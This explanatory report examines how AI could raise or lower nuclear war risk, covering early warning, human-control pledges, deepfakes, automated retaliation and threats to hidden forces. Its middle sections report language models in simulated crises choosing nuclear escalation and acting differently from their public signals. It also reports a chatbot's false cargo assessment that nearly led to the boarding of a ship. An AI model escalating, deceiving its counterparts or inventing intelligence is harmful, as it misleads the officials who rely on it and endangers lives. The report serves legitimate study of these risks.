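AI might have caught several of the historical failures. Agahi suggests that software could look for odd patterns in sensor readings that point to broken equipment. The missile counts that jumped erratically in 1980 were such a pattern. Software could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, which might have helped in 1983.

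AI could also give leaders more time. If software does an analysis in thirty seconds that takes staff four minutes, the president gains three and a half minutes for a decision that may have to be made within ten. Messmer thinks longer decision times could greatly reduce the risk of war by mistake. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear weapons policy at the US State Department, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI will greatly improve early warning and should be used throughout the command system, provided that the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

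This case is plausible, and the base-rate example supports part of it, because fewer false alarms make each remaining alarm more credible. It is strongest for software that checks one sensor at a time and leaves the second alone, and weaker for software that merges the sensors, even if merging them improves accuracy on an ordinary day. The gain in time also depends on states not using it to respond sooner, a condition Higgins sets.

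Similar AI systems could make false alarms either less or more dangerous than they are now, depending on how carefully a state uses them. No public evidence shows which effect is larger.

### China's move towards launch on warning

China used to rely on a small force that would retaliate after an attack had landed. It is now building the means to launch before an attack lands, a posture that American analysts call early warning counterstrike. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, agree with Kristensen and Korda that China has built both kinds of sensor, but they think it probably lacks a firm rule that both must confirm an attack.

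The evidence from China is mostly about priorities. Chinese military texts stress rapid response and seldom discuss false alarms. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missing a real attack, whereas American analysts worried more about false alarms. More recently, the head of an office in a research academy of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, won praise for removing security measures that slowed down command.

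Richter and Tom also found several studies by researchers linked to the Chinese military that use machine learning to fuse data from different sensors into a single assessment. Fusion reduces noise and keeps the system working if one sensor fails. But once the data are fused, officers may be unable to tell which sensor detected what. Under pressure, they might rely on a high-confidence combined assessment instead of checking whether two separate systems agree.

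Chinese engineers, however, have published work on the causes of false alarms in infrared satellites and ways to suppress them. In 2021 an expert in the Chinese military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to maintain an automated retaliation system. Sensor fusion is also compatible with a two-sensor rule if the fused result is only advisory, or if a separate algorithm assesses the data from each type of sensor.

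Richter and Tom admit that outsiders cannot judge China's rules with high confidence. Published engineering papers reflect researchers' interests, and commanders may have a strict rule that has never been published. The concern is that China is adopting a faster posture while its experts publicly express more trust in better software than in independent confirmation.

### Promises of human control

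In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments the same year. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) reports that on 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This statement is narrower than the American promise because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that the statement was not really an agreement, only the same sentence in both governments' accounts of a meeting.

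American law followed a month later with section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, which states that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, a group that helped to develop the provision, points out that it allows AI in early warning. The provision is a statement of policy and sets no standard for the accuracy of warning systems. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, according to LawAI, a legal research organisation, but that requirement is not specific to nuclear weapons.

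On 1 December 2025, the United Nations General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

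These votes don't mean that the nuclear states want machines to decide. RSIS reports that the United States, Britain and France objected to the text because it left out the possible benefits of AI, and that Russia wanted the nuclear states to discuss the matter among themselves first. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, explains that the United States had a broader objection to a companion resolution on military AI, which it feared would be a first step towards global control of the technology.

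The companion resolution led to an informal meeting in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first meeting under UN auspices on military AI and international security. The nuclear resolution put its subject on the agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session, where India endorsed the principle that humans should decide on nuclear use (The Tribune, *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans, not AI*). The resolution isn't legally binding, and Saltini and Pan see no simple way to verify any of these promises.

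### Why human control does not cure bad information

Even perfect compliance with a rule to keep a human in the loop would leave a president free to act on a false report, as Kimball warned. The human helps only if they have a reason to doubt the report, time to act on that doubt, and a source of information that doesn't depend on the same software.

Saltini and Pan want states to limit the probability of an accidental launch, and suggest a ceiling of 1 in 10 million a year. Their method comes from nuclear power regulation. It starts with an initial failure, such as an AI system that generates false threat data, and estimates the chance that each later safeguard also fails.

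Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system produces a convincing false attack once in ten years. Automatic checks miss 1 in 100 of these, operators miss 1 in 20 of the rest, and a leader who receives one launches 1 time in 100. The yearly risk is

*0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0000005*

or 1 in 2 million, five times the proposed ceiling. If operators came to trust the system so much that they missed half of the false attacks that reached them, the risk would rise to 1 in 200,000. A human makes the final decision in both cases.

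Saltini and Pan concede that this kind of analysis handles human and organisational failures poorly, and that states may be unable to measure the risk with confidence. As with the two sensors, analysts can multiply the probabilities only if each one accounts for the failures before it, because a false report good enough to convince trained operators is more likely than most to convince a president.

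## AI advice, forged evidence and automated threats in a nuclear crisis

AI can mislead leaders even if every warning system works. In the hours or weeks before anyone considers a launch, their staff may use AI to interpret an enemy's movements and draft options. The enemy may use it to forge evidence or make a threat more believable.

A mistake of this kind may already have brought two nuclear powers close to a clash. In *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*, Thorne recounts a CNN investigation into an incident in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An American special operations analyst asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and it wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. By the time an official found the error, armed personnel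 were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air.

One of CNN's sources claimed the report "almost started a war", though boarding a ship is several steps short of nuclear war. But people made every decision in this episode, and the false claim became harder to question once it looked like ordinary intelligence.

### Speed, overload and blind spots

*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that existing AI could make a crisis more dangerous by speeding up escalation, flooding leaders with information and amplifying blind spots in human thinking.

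Crises can spiral when each side's precautions look to the other like preparations for an attack. If each side takes six hours to interpret the other's last move and choose a reply, they make four moves a day between them. If software cuts the six hours to thirty minutes, they make 48, and diplomats have far less time between moves to explain that a troop movement was only an exercise. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, note that leaders in a crisis often need to see it from the opponent's side, or slow it down until tempers cool. AI's speed and lack of emotion, usually strengths, may be weaknesses here.

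More information can also make judgement worse. If software tracks 1,000 possible signs of an attack, and each gives a false positive on 1% of days, about ten will appear on an ordinary day. A leader who already fears an attack could take those ten as confirmation. Leaders with no time to read everything also have to rely on a summary, which contains only what the software left in.

One blind spot is psychic numbing, studied by the psychologist Slovic. People's concern for victims doesn't grow in proportion to their number, so a million deaths may not feel much worse than a thousand. A briefing that lists deaths as just one column in a table of options wouldn't help correct this.

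These mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has measured them in a nuclear crisis. Researchers can more easily test whether AI's advice favours force, by putting AI models in simulated crises and counting how often they choose it.

### Payne's simulated crises

This line of research started in 2024, when Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In each simulation, a single model played eight countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. According to Elbaum and Panter, all five models were prone to sudden escalation. GPT-4-Base was the worst, and it was the only model whose developers had not used human feedback to shape its behaviour.

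In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate experiment at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. Twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could run for up to 40.

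On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose both a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at once. They picked from 30 actions, which they saw as descriptions without numbers:

| Part of the ladder | Number of options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | a symbolic gesture of restraint; complete surrender |
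| Return to the start | 1 | all forces go back to their positions before the crisis |
| Conventional escalation | 11 | formal protests; sanctions; all-out conventional war |
| Nuclear threshold | 5 | a nuclear test; a threat; a tactical strike on a military target |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | a strike on a base in the enemy's homeland; a threat to destroy cities |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | an attack on the capital and population centres |

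Payne also simulated accidents. Whenever a side took an action at the nuclear level, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one, up to three steps higher. Only that side knew the change was an accident.

At least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use (against military targets in or near a battle) in 95% of games, and at least one reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat in 76%. The 95% may overstate actual use because the ladder ranks a threat to destroy cities above a tactical strike, so a side that only made the threat would also count as having crossed the tactical threshold. In one game, Claude's written reasoning described such a threat as "staying below actual nuclear use".

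The models behaved very differently from one another:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% of games | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use threshold | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat threshold | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

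Claude escalated steadily but never reached all-out war. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time, which made it look reliable. At higher levels it usually did more than it had signalled, and its opponents failed to adjust.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so cautious that it crossed the tactical threshold in only 17% of games and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it crossed that threshold in every game. It started all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident. It had chosen a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and the simulation escalated both choices to all-out war.

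Gemini was erratic, and its actions matched its signals only half the time. It was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately, doing so by the fourth turn of a scenario with intelligence reports of an imminent enemy first strike.

No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was returning to the pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

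Payne offers two explanations for the models' readiness to use nuclear weapons. The models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Or the human taboo against using nuclear weapons may be weaker than it looks, because every crisis we can study ended without their use.

Payne's accident rule intervened in 86% of the games. Qubit's *A mesterséges intelligencia a legtöbb háborús konfliktust atombombával próbálná megoldani* (2026), a Hungarian news report, makes the results look worse by presenting unexpected escalation in 86% of the conflicts as errors by the models. It also reports that James Johnson, a security scholar at the University of Aberdeen, found the results worrying because bad decisions by one side led to more bad decisions.

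### How much the answers depend on the question

A larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), produced much calmer answers. It gave eight models 151 nuclear policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising and how threatening the situation sounded. It asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

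Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them much more often. The share of answers that recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

The answers were also unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asked only once would not see this variation. But consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

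The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the wording of the prompt did. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference isn't necessarily bias, since some states do plan to threaten nuclear use earlier than others. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic strike raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

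These results differ from Payne's partly because Jensen and colleagues count single answers, while Payne counts whole games. An average game had about 16 turns, with two decisions in each. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would contain at least one. So even an adviser that rarely recommends a strike could be dangerous in a long crisis.

But 47% is far below 95%, and Payne's rules probably explain much of the difference. The side that takes the more forceful action gains territory in proportion to how much more forceful it is. In one scenario, both players are also told that the side that strikes first "will likely survive and dominate", so if their instructions were true, the models had good reason to escalate.

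Even the language of the prompt can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a country that could destroy a non-nuclear opponent with no risk of retaliation. Every run of a scenario used the same conflict history and ended with a single decision by the model. When the country was already winning and a strike was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 53% of the English runs and 13% of the Japanese ones. When the two countries were level, Sonnet's rate fell from 93% in English to 17% in Japanese, but when its country was losing, the rate only fell from 97% to 90%. Five other models recommended launching in most runs regardless of language.

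Touchent then told Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. The instruction itself had a large effect, since Sonnet launched in only 40% of runs when given the English prompt without it. Claude had translated the prompts, so the Japanese versions may have differed in tone, although this doesn't easily explain why Gemini's behavior changed too.

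Sonnet's reasoning in English offers a clue to the cause. Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where this reasoning mentioned moral considerations, and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Touchent cannot tell whether the moral language caused the restraint. Either way, most of the recommendations to launch didn't mention the dead, which made them the least likely to help a leader overcome psychic numbing.

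Small changes can make a model less aggressive as well as more. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera's experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B, which they expected to be hard to restrain because it had little safety training. Lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking it, in fewer than 50 extra words, to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57%. Nuclear actions fell to zero, although there had been only about six in the ten original runs.

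Elbaum and Panter conclude that it is premature to restrict language models in national security work. Their results show that an operator who wants restraint can get more of it, at least from this model. But the experiment didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that always recommended surrender would have scored very well. A government in a real crisis will also want to win, and its staff could write fifty words of instructions that push the model toward escalation.

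### From simulations to real advice

The models had nothing at stake in any of these tests, and the instructions often discouraged restraint. Touchent told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and made launching the surest way to win. Touchent also presented the decision as a move in an academic game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The launch rates are therefore weak evidence of what the same models would recommend to a real general who asked them directly.

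Payne argues that the Cold War setting didn't prime the models, because all three received the same country profiles and scenarios but behaved very differently, and because imitating the Cold War should have led to careful crises that ended without nuclear use. These are good reasons to doubt that the setting dictated the results, but they don't rule out that the rules pushed all three models towards force, each in its own way.

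Payne also concedes that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the effect of time pressure is hard to separate from the effect of the scenario itself. He expected newer models to soon replace the three he tested, and they have.

The largest gap is that neither Payne, Jensen and colleagues nor Touchent gave the same problems to human players. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Max Lamparth and others that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but that game had no nuclear options. Without a human comparison, it is unclear whether a model that recommends nuclear threats in 20% of answers is worse than a president's human advisers or no different.

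According to Payne, militaries already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support, and will probably use it more in selecting targets and assessing escalation. This is his reply to the common objection that nobody would let a chatbot decide on a launch. He agrees that no one proposes this, and seven of the nine nuclear states have promised in some form to keep humans in control. The Chinese ship, an example of AI used in intelligence analysis, supports the concern about false information but doesn't show that an AI recommendation to use force would persuade a president.

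For AI advice to cause a nuclear war, leaders have to see it, it has to be more aggressive than the advice they would otherwise get, and they have to follow it when they would have held back without it. The games mainly provide evidence about how aggressive the advice would be. Jensen and colleagues call for experiments that put people and models together and measure whether the advice changes decisions. We would learn much more about the risk from these experiments than from another tournament between models.

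### Forged evidence

In an essay for Foreign Affairs in December 2025, Erin Dumbacher warned that a deepfake (a convincing fake video, image or recording) could persuade a nuclear-armed leader that an enemy was about to strike first. Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, a Bulgarian summary of the essay, gives two earlier examples from the war in Ukraine. A few weeks after the 2022 invasion, a deepfake of Volodymyr Zelensky told Ukrainians to lay down their arms. In 2023, a deepfake of Vladimir Putin appeared to interrupt state television to announce full mobilisation.

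Neither fake is known to have changed a government's military decisions. A state with its own satellites can check a forged image of launchers leaving a missile base by photographing the base again. A fake video also produces no heat signature or radar echo, so on its own it is unlikely to trigger a launch.

The greater danger is a forgery followed by a false alarm. In the earlier example of a single sensor, raising the daily chance of an attack from one in a million to one in 1,000 raised the share of real alarms from about 1% to about 91%. A forged video of an enemy leader ordering an attack could raise a president's estimate of that daily chance by the same amount without changing the true risk. The president would then be about 91% sure that an alarm was real when the chance was about 1%. Staff might expose the video within hours, but the president would have only minutes to respond to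 a missile warning.

Dumbacher adds that Donald Trump and many of his close advisers sometimes repost deepfakes on social media. Even if they don't believe what they repost, this shows that forgeries can reach a president without passing through the intelligence agencies that might have caught them.

She also worries about unintended errors, such as an AI intelligence platform wrongly reporting a mobilisation or an attack with a dirty bomb (a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material). She proposes keeping people in control of early warning until engineers stop AI from inventing facts. That would help with the platform but not with the video, which works by deceiving the people in control.

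Leaders who know that voices and faces are easy to fake may also dismiss a genuine message from an enemy who is trying to end the crisis. Secure hotlines help if both sides have agreed on them beforehand and answer them.

### Perimeter and automated threats

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system for nuclear retaliation during the Cold War. It was called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, and Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe how it worked:

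1. Once someone had switched it on, the system watched for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, using sensors for radiation, tremors and air pressure.
2. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the Soviet leadership.
3. If it couldn't, it assumed that the leaders were dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

A person still had to make the final decision, and the system needed nothing like modern AI. Its defensive purpose was to ensure retaliation even if an enemy killed the leadership first. Soviet leaders who trusted it therefore had less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning.

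Schwartz and Horowitz ask whether a state could use automation for attack instead. A threat of nuclear war against an opponent that can retaliate is hard to make credible, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested a way around this, which he illustrated with two mountaineers tied together. A climber's threat to jump isn't believable, but he can move closer to the edge, which makes a fatal slip more likely, and the other may give in. Handing the launch decision to a machine similarly raises the risk for both states, because the machine's decision won't depend on whether launching is rational unless someone programs it to.

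Survey experiments tested this on British Members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries against giving certain kinds of military help. Each participant read one of three randomly assigned warnings: an ambiguous threat, an explicit nuclear threat under ordinary human control, or an explicit nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out. The experiments then measured how likely participants thought nuclear use was if NATO gave that help, and how willing they were to back down.

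Explicit threats were more credible and more effective than ambiguous ones. The evidence for automation was weaker. All three samples gave at least some sign that automating threats made them more credible or more effective, but Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent". That cautious account is a better guide than their later article for a wider audience, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), which says without qualification that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down.

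Automation also had drawbacks for Russia in the scenario. Compared with ambiguous threats, automated ones made the public see Russia as more dangerous, support more military spending and favour nuclear disarmament less. The public thought automated threats were more likely than non-automated ones to lead to accidental nuclear use, but the MPs did not.

The experiment's participants learned from the scenario that the threat was automated, but in a real crisis NATO would have to work out whether Russia had really given up control or had kept a hidden way to cancel the launch. The threat loses much of its advantage if a state can't prove that it has given up control. Most MPs would also have little say in such a crisis, and answering a survey is much easier than making a decision that puts London at risk.

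Automating a nuclear threat can raise the risk of war even if it makes the other side less likely to defy the threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that NATO would defy an ordinary Russian nuclear threat 80% of the time, and that Russia would then carry it out 2% of the time. The chance of nuclear war is 1.6%. If automation cuts the chance of defiance to 60% but raises the chance of a launch after defiance to 10%, the chance of war rises to 6%. The chance of defiance would have to fall below 16% for automation to make war less likely, even without counting the risk that the system launches by mistake.

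Lowther and McGiffin want to automate American retaliation for deterrence, not coercion, so their system would succeed if it never had to act. Like Perimeter's builders, they want retaliation to be certain even after a surprise attack.

The danger of such a system would depend on what triggers it. Software that acted on early warning would be exposed to every kind of false alarm, with no officer like Petrov to question the warning. A system like Perimeter, which waits for explosions on home soil, would be much harder to fool, because sunlight reflected off clouds doesn't produce a seismic signal. But a single terrorist bomb in the capital could meet both of Perimeter's conditions, an explosion and lost contact with the leadership. The officer in the bunker would then have to work out, perhaps without contact with anyone outside, whether there was an enemy to retaliate against.

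## Whether AI could expose hidden nuclear forces to attack

A state that is sure it could retaliate after a surprise attack can wait when its warning systems show incoming missiles. That assurance depends on keeping its second-strike forces hidden, because missiles have long been accurate enough to destroy silos. If AI helped a rival find submarines, or the trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles, the states that rely on them might feel they had to launch these weapons early or lose them.

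Strategists use the term "splendid first strike" for an attack that destroys an enemy's entire arsenal. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2025 that AI is unlikely to make such a strike possible. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, they described three ways to stop an enemy from retaliating: destroy its weapons, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down its missiles in flight.

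Others are more worried. According to *AI and ISR*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that new technology is making nuclear forces harder to hide. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, describe three workshops at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The participants agreed that AI could seriously weaken nuclear deterrence by 2040, but they did not agree on how. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s.

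Even a state that only suspects its hidden nuclear forces can be found may take dangerous precautions. It might send its missile trucks out of their garrisons early in a crisis, which an enemy could mistake for preparation to attack. It might let junior commanders launch without orders, in case an attack cuts them off from the capital. Or it might plan to launch on warning of an attack, which makes every false alarm more dangerous.

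### Missile launchers on the road

American satellites, aircraft and radio receivers probably already collect more data than analysts can examine. Software could search this data for missile launchers, and it could be trained on the many photographs of launchers that China has paraded through Beijing. The main benefit would be narrowing down where a launcher might be, because an attacker who can't pinpoint it has to bomb that whole area.

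Satellites first have to see the launcher. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that satellite cameras can see the land below only about 30% of the time, because of darkness and cloud. In 2021, the skies over four American nuclear bases were all clear enough for imaging at the same time for less than 1% of the year.

Radar works at night and through cloud, but watching a large country continuously takes many satellites. Small radar satellites now cost $5–10 million each, compared with about $1 billion each for the satellites in a 2007 military design. But each small satellite can survey only about a hundredth as much ground, so matching the coverage of one large satellite would still cost $0.5–1 billion.

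*Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald's MIT thesis, finds that tracking mobile launchers by radar would take at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap countermeasures could defeat the system. Crews can hang netting over roads, build decoys and move in short bursts. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) adds that other scholars greatly underestimate how hard launchers are to track because they implicitly assume that crews will operate them badly.

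Software also has to tell launchers from ordinary traffic. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that if it mistook 0.01% of other vehicles for launchers, it could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. This implies about a million other vehicles per launcher. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a launcher that looked exactly like a common truck.

Software can also overestimate its own accuracy. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles was right only 25% of the time after a change in viewing angle, but its own estimate was 90%. Newer software is probably better, but developers can't train it on countermeasures that an enemy keeps secret until a war.

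The attacker then has to destroy the launcher, which may have moved during the 20 to 40 minutes a ballistic missile takes to arrive. If the launcher can leave the road or choose between several roads, Fetter and Sankaran think an attacker would need at least several dozen warheads to cover every place it could have reached. At three dozen warheads per launcher, attacking 100 launchers would take 3,600 warheads, almost the entire American stockpile.

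Geist and Lohn give lower numbers for weapons fired from closer. Three large warheads with a ten-minute flight, or one or two accurate cruise missiles from nearby, could cover one launcher. But moving that many weapons so close would alarm the state they threatened and might provoke the war both sides wanted to avoid.

Better satellite tracking only matters once a crisis has sent the launchers onto the roads. In peacetime, Russia and China keep them in their garrisons, as Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, so a surprise attack could hit them there without any tracking.

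### Submarines

Submarines are much harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite searches for surface wakes.

Wakes probably wouldn't help much in finding submarines. Pimpale cites research showing that radar can detect them under certain conditions. But Fetter and Sankaran note that even a shallow, fast submarine only raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite could detect only if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves, so a captain who wants to hide can go slow and deep. Pimpale also suggests satellites with lidar, which uses pulses of light and could detect submarines down to 200 metres, but lidar needs clear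 weather.

A submarine's steel hull also disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so software that recognised a signal eight times fainter would only double a sensor's range. Ordinary magnetic sensors can detect a submarine from a few hundred metres away, and future quantum sensors might detect one from several kilometres away.

Even that would not make submarines easy to find in the open ocean. American submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres and still reach targets in Russia. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that scanning this area once a day, with sensors that have a range of 5 kilometres, would take 10,000 flying drones or 100,000 underwater ones, all operating continuously. An underwater drone would also need nuclear power to keep up with a submarine after finding it.

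Geography makes some submarines easier to find than others. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Magnetic sensors might work in similar places today, such as the Luzon Strait between Taiwan and the Philippines. But Russia and China can keep their submarines in waters near home, which are easier to defend, and play recordings of submarines underwater to confuse enemy sonar. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick that concludes missile submarines will probably remain reliable for retaliation for at least another 20 years.

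### Command networks

An attacker could try to block the launch order instead of destroying the weapons. AI is already good at finding flaws in software, and Pimpale suggests that attackers could use it to confuse or delay an enemy's early warning. Nuclear networks have had serious flaws before. In the 1990s the Pentagon discovered an electronic back door through which outsiders could have sent launch orders to its submarines.

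Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. Software can't destroy a bunker 700 metres underground, and states keep backup systems that run on different software and frequencies. An attacker can't test malware on the real network, because a failed test might look like the start of a war. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws.

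Even a complete break in communications may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may order the commander to retaliate. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. An attack on a nuclear communications network might therefore only delay retaliation. It could also start a war by accident, because a state that found an intruder in its network might be unable to tell spying from preparation for a first strike.

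### Missile defence

Missile defence is most threatening in combination with a first strike, because it then only has to stop the missiles that survive the strike. The United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of hitting its target. If the interceptors' failures were independent, firing four at each incoming missile would stop it about 96% of the time. But the United States would run out of interceptors after 11 missiles, and would have only a 63% chance of stopping all 11.

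AI could help predict a missile's path, tell warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. But decoys are usually much cheaper than interceptors, and a rival can disguise its missile tests so that software learns the wrong patterns. Winter-Levy says a system costing around $3.5 trillion over 20 years might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. States could also bypass missile defences, for example with Poseidon, a nuclear-armed Russian torpedo that steers itself.

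The American missile defence programme, Golden Dome, includes satellites that would ram missiles while their engines are still burning. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, call this the programme's most contentious element. The engines burn for only three to five minutes, so an interceptor has to be nearby at launch, and most of the satellites would be too far away. Pimpale imagines about 100,000 such satellites.

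### The need for near-perfect success

These difficulties compound, because an attacker has to defeat nearly all of an enemy's forces at once. Suppose an enemy has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is

*0.9^10 ≈ 0.35*

or about 35%. For a 90% chance of finding them all, the attacker would need a 99% chance of finding each. Finding them isn't enough, either. If finding, tracking and destroying a submarine each succeed 97% of the time, the chance of doing all three to a single submarine is about 91%. The attacker also has to deal with the trucks, and a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers gives only a 37% chance of destroying them all.

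The chances of finding each submarine may not be independent. If a new detection method works either on every submarine or on none, the chance of finding all ten rises to 90%. But there is also a 10% chance that all ten escape, each carrying as many as 200 warheads. Nobody could safely test the method against a whole enemy fleet beforehand, so a leader would have to accept that risk based on engineers' assurances.

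An attacker needs a perfect strike only if any retaliation at all would be unacceptable. Most academics take roughly that view, according to Winter-Levy, but American policy has long aimed at damage limitation because losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. If the attacker in the example would accept the escape of one submarine, its chance of success rises from 35% to 74%. That is a lot to accept, since one submarine can carry 200 warheads. Better software can't determine how much damage a leader would accept, because that is a political question.

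### A large lead in AI

Building 100,000 underwater drones is physically possible but very expensive. Pimpale argues that AI could change this by automating engineering and cutting the cost of military hardware to a tenth. If an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, the attacker can afford to overwhelm the defence. But if the leading state's interceptors cost $100,000 while its rival still pays $1 million per missile, the defence has the advantage.

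The evidence for a tenfold saving is weak. Pimpale examines two American rocket companies, where research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending. Even if AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their current level. Cutting them to a tenth would also require much cheaper manufacturing and parts. Pimpale expects some savings there, because parts makers also spend heavily on engineering and testing.

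Rivals would also see tens of thousands of satellites or drones being deployed and have time to respond. Some responses, such as netting and decoys, are cheap and don't require advanced AI. Others, such as sabotaging the leading country's AI projects, are more dangerous.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that their case is weaker if AI improves very fast. The risk depends on whether one state can turn progress into a military advantage faster than others can adapt. Rivals would find it especially hard to notice software that extracts more from data a state already collects, so they could enter a period of real vulnerability without knowing it.

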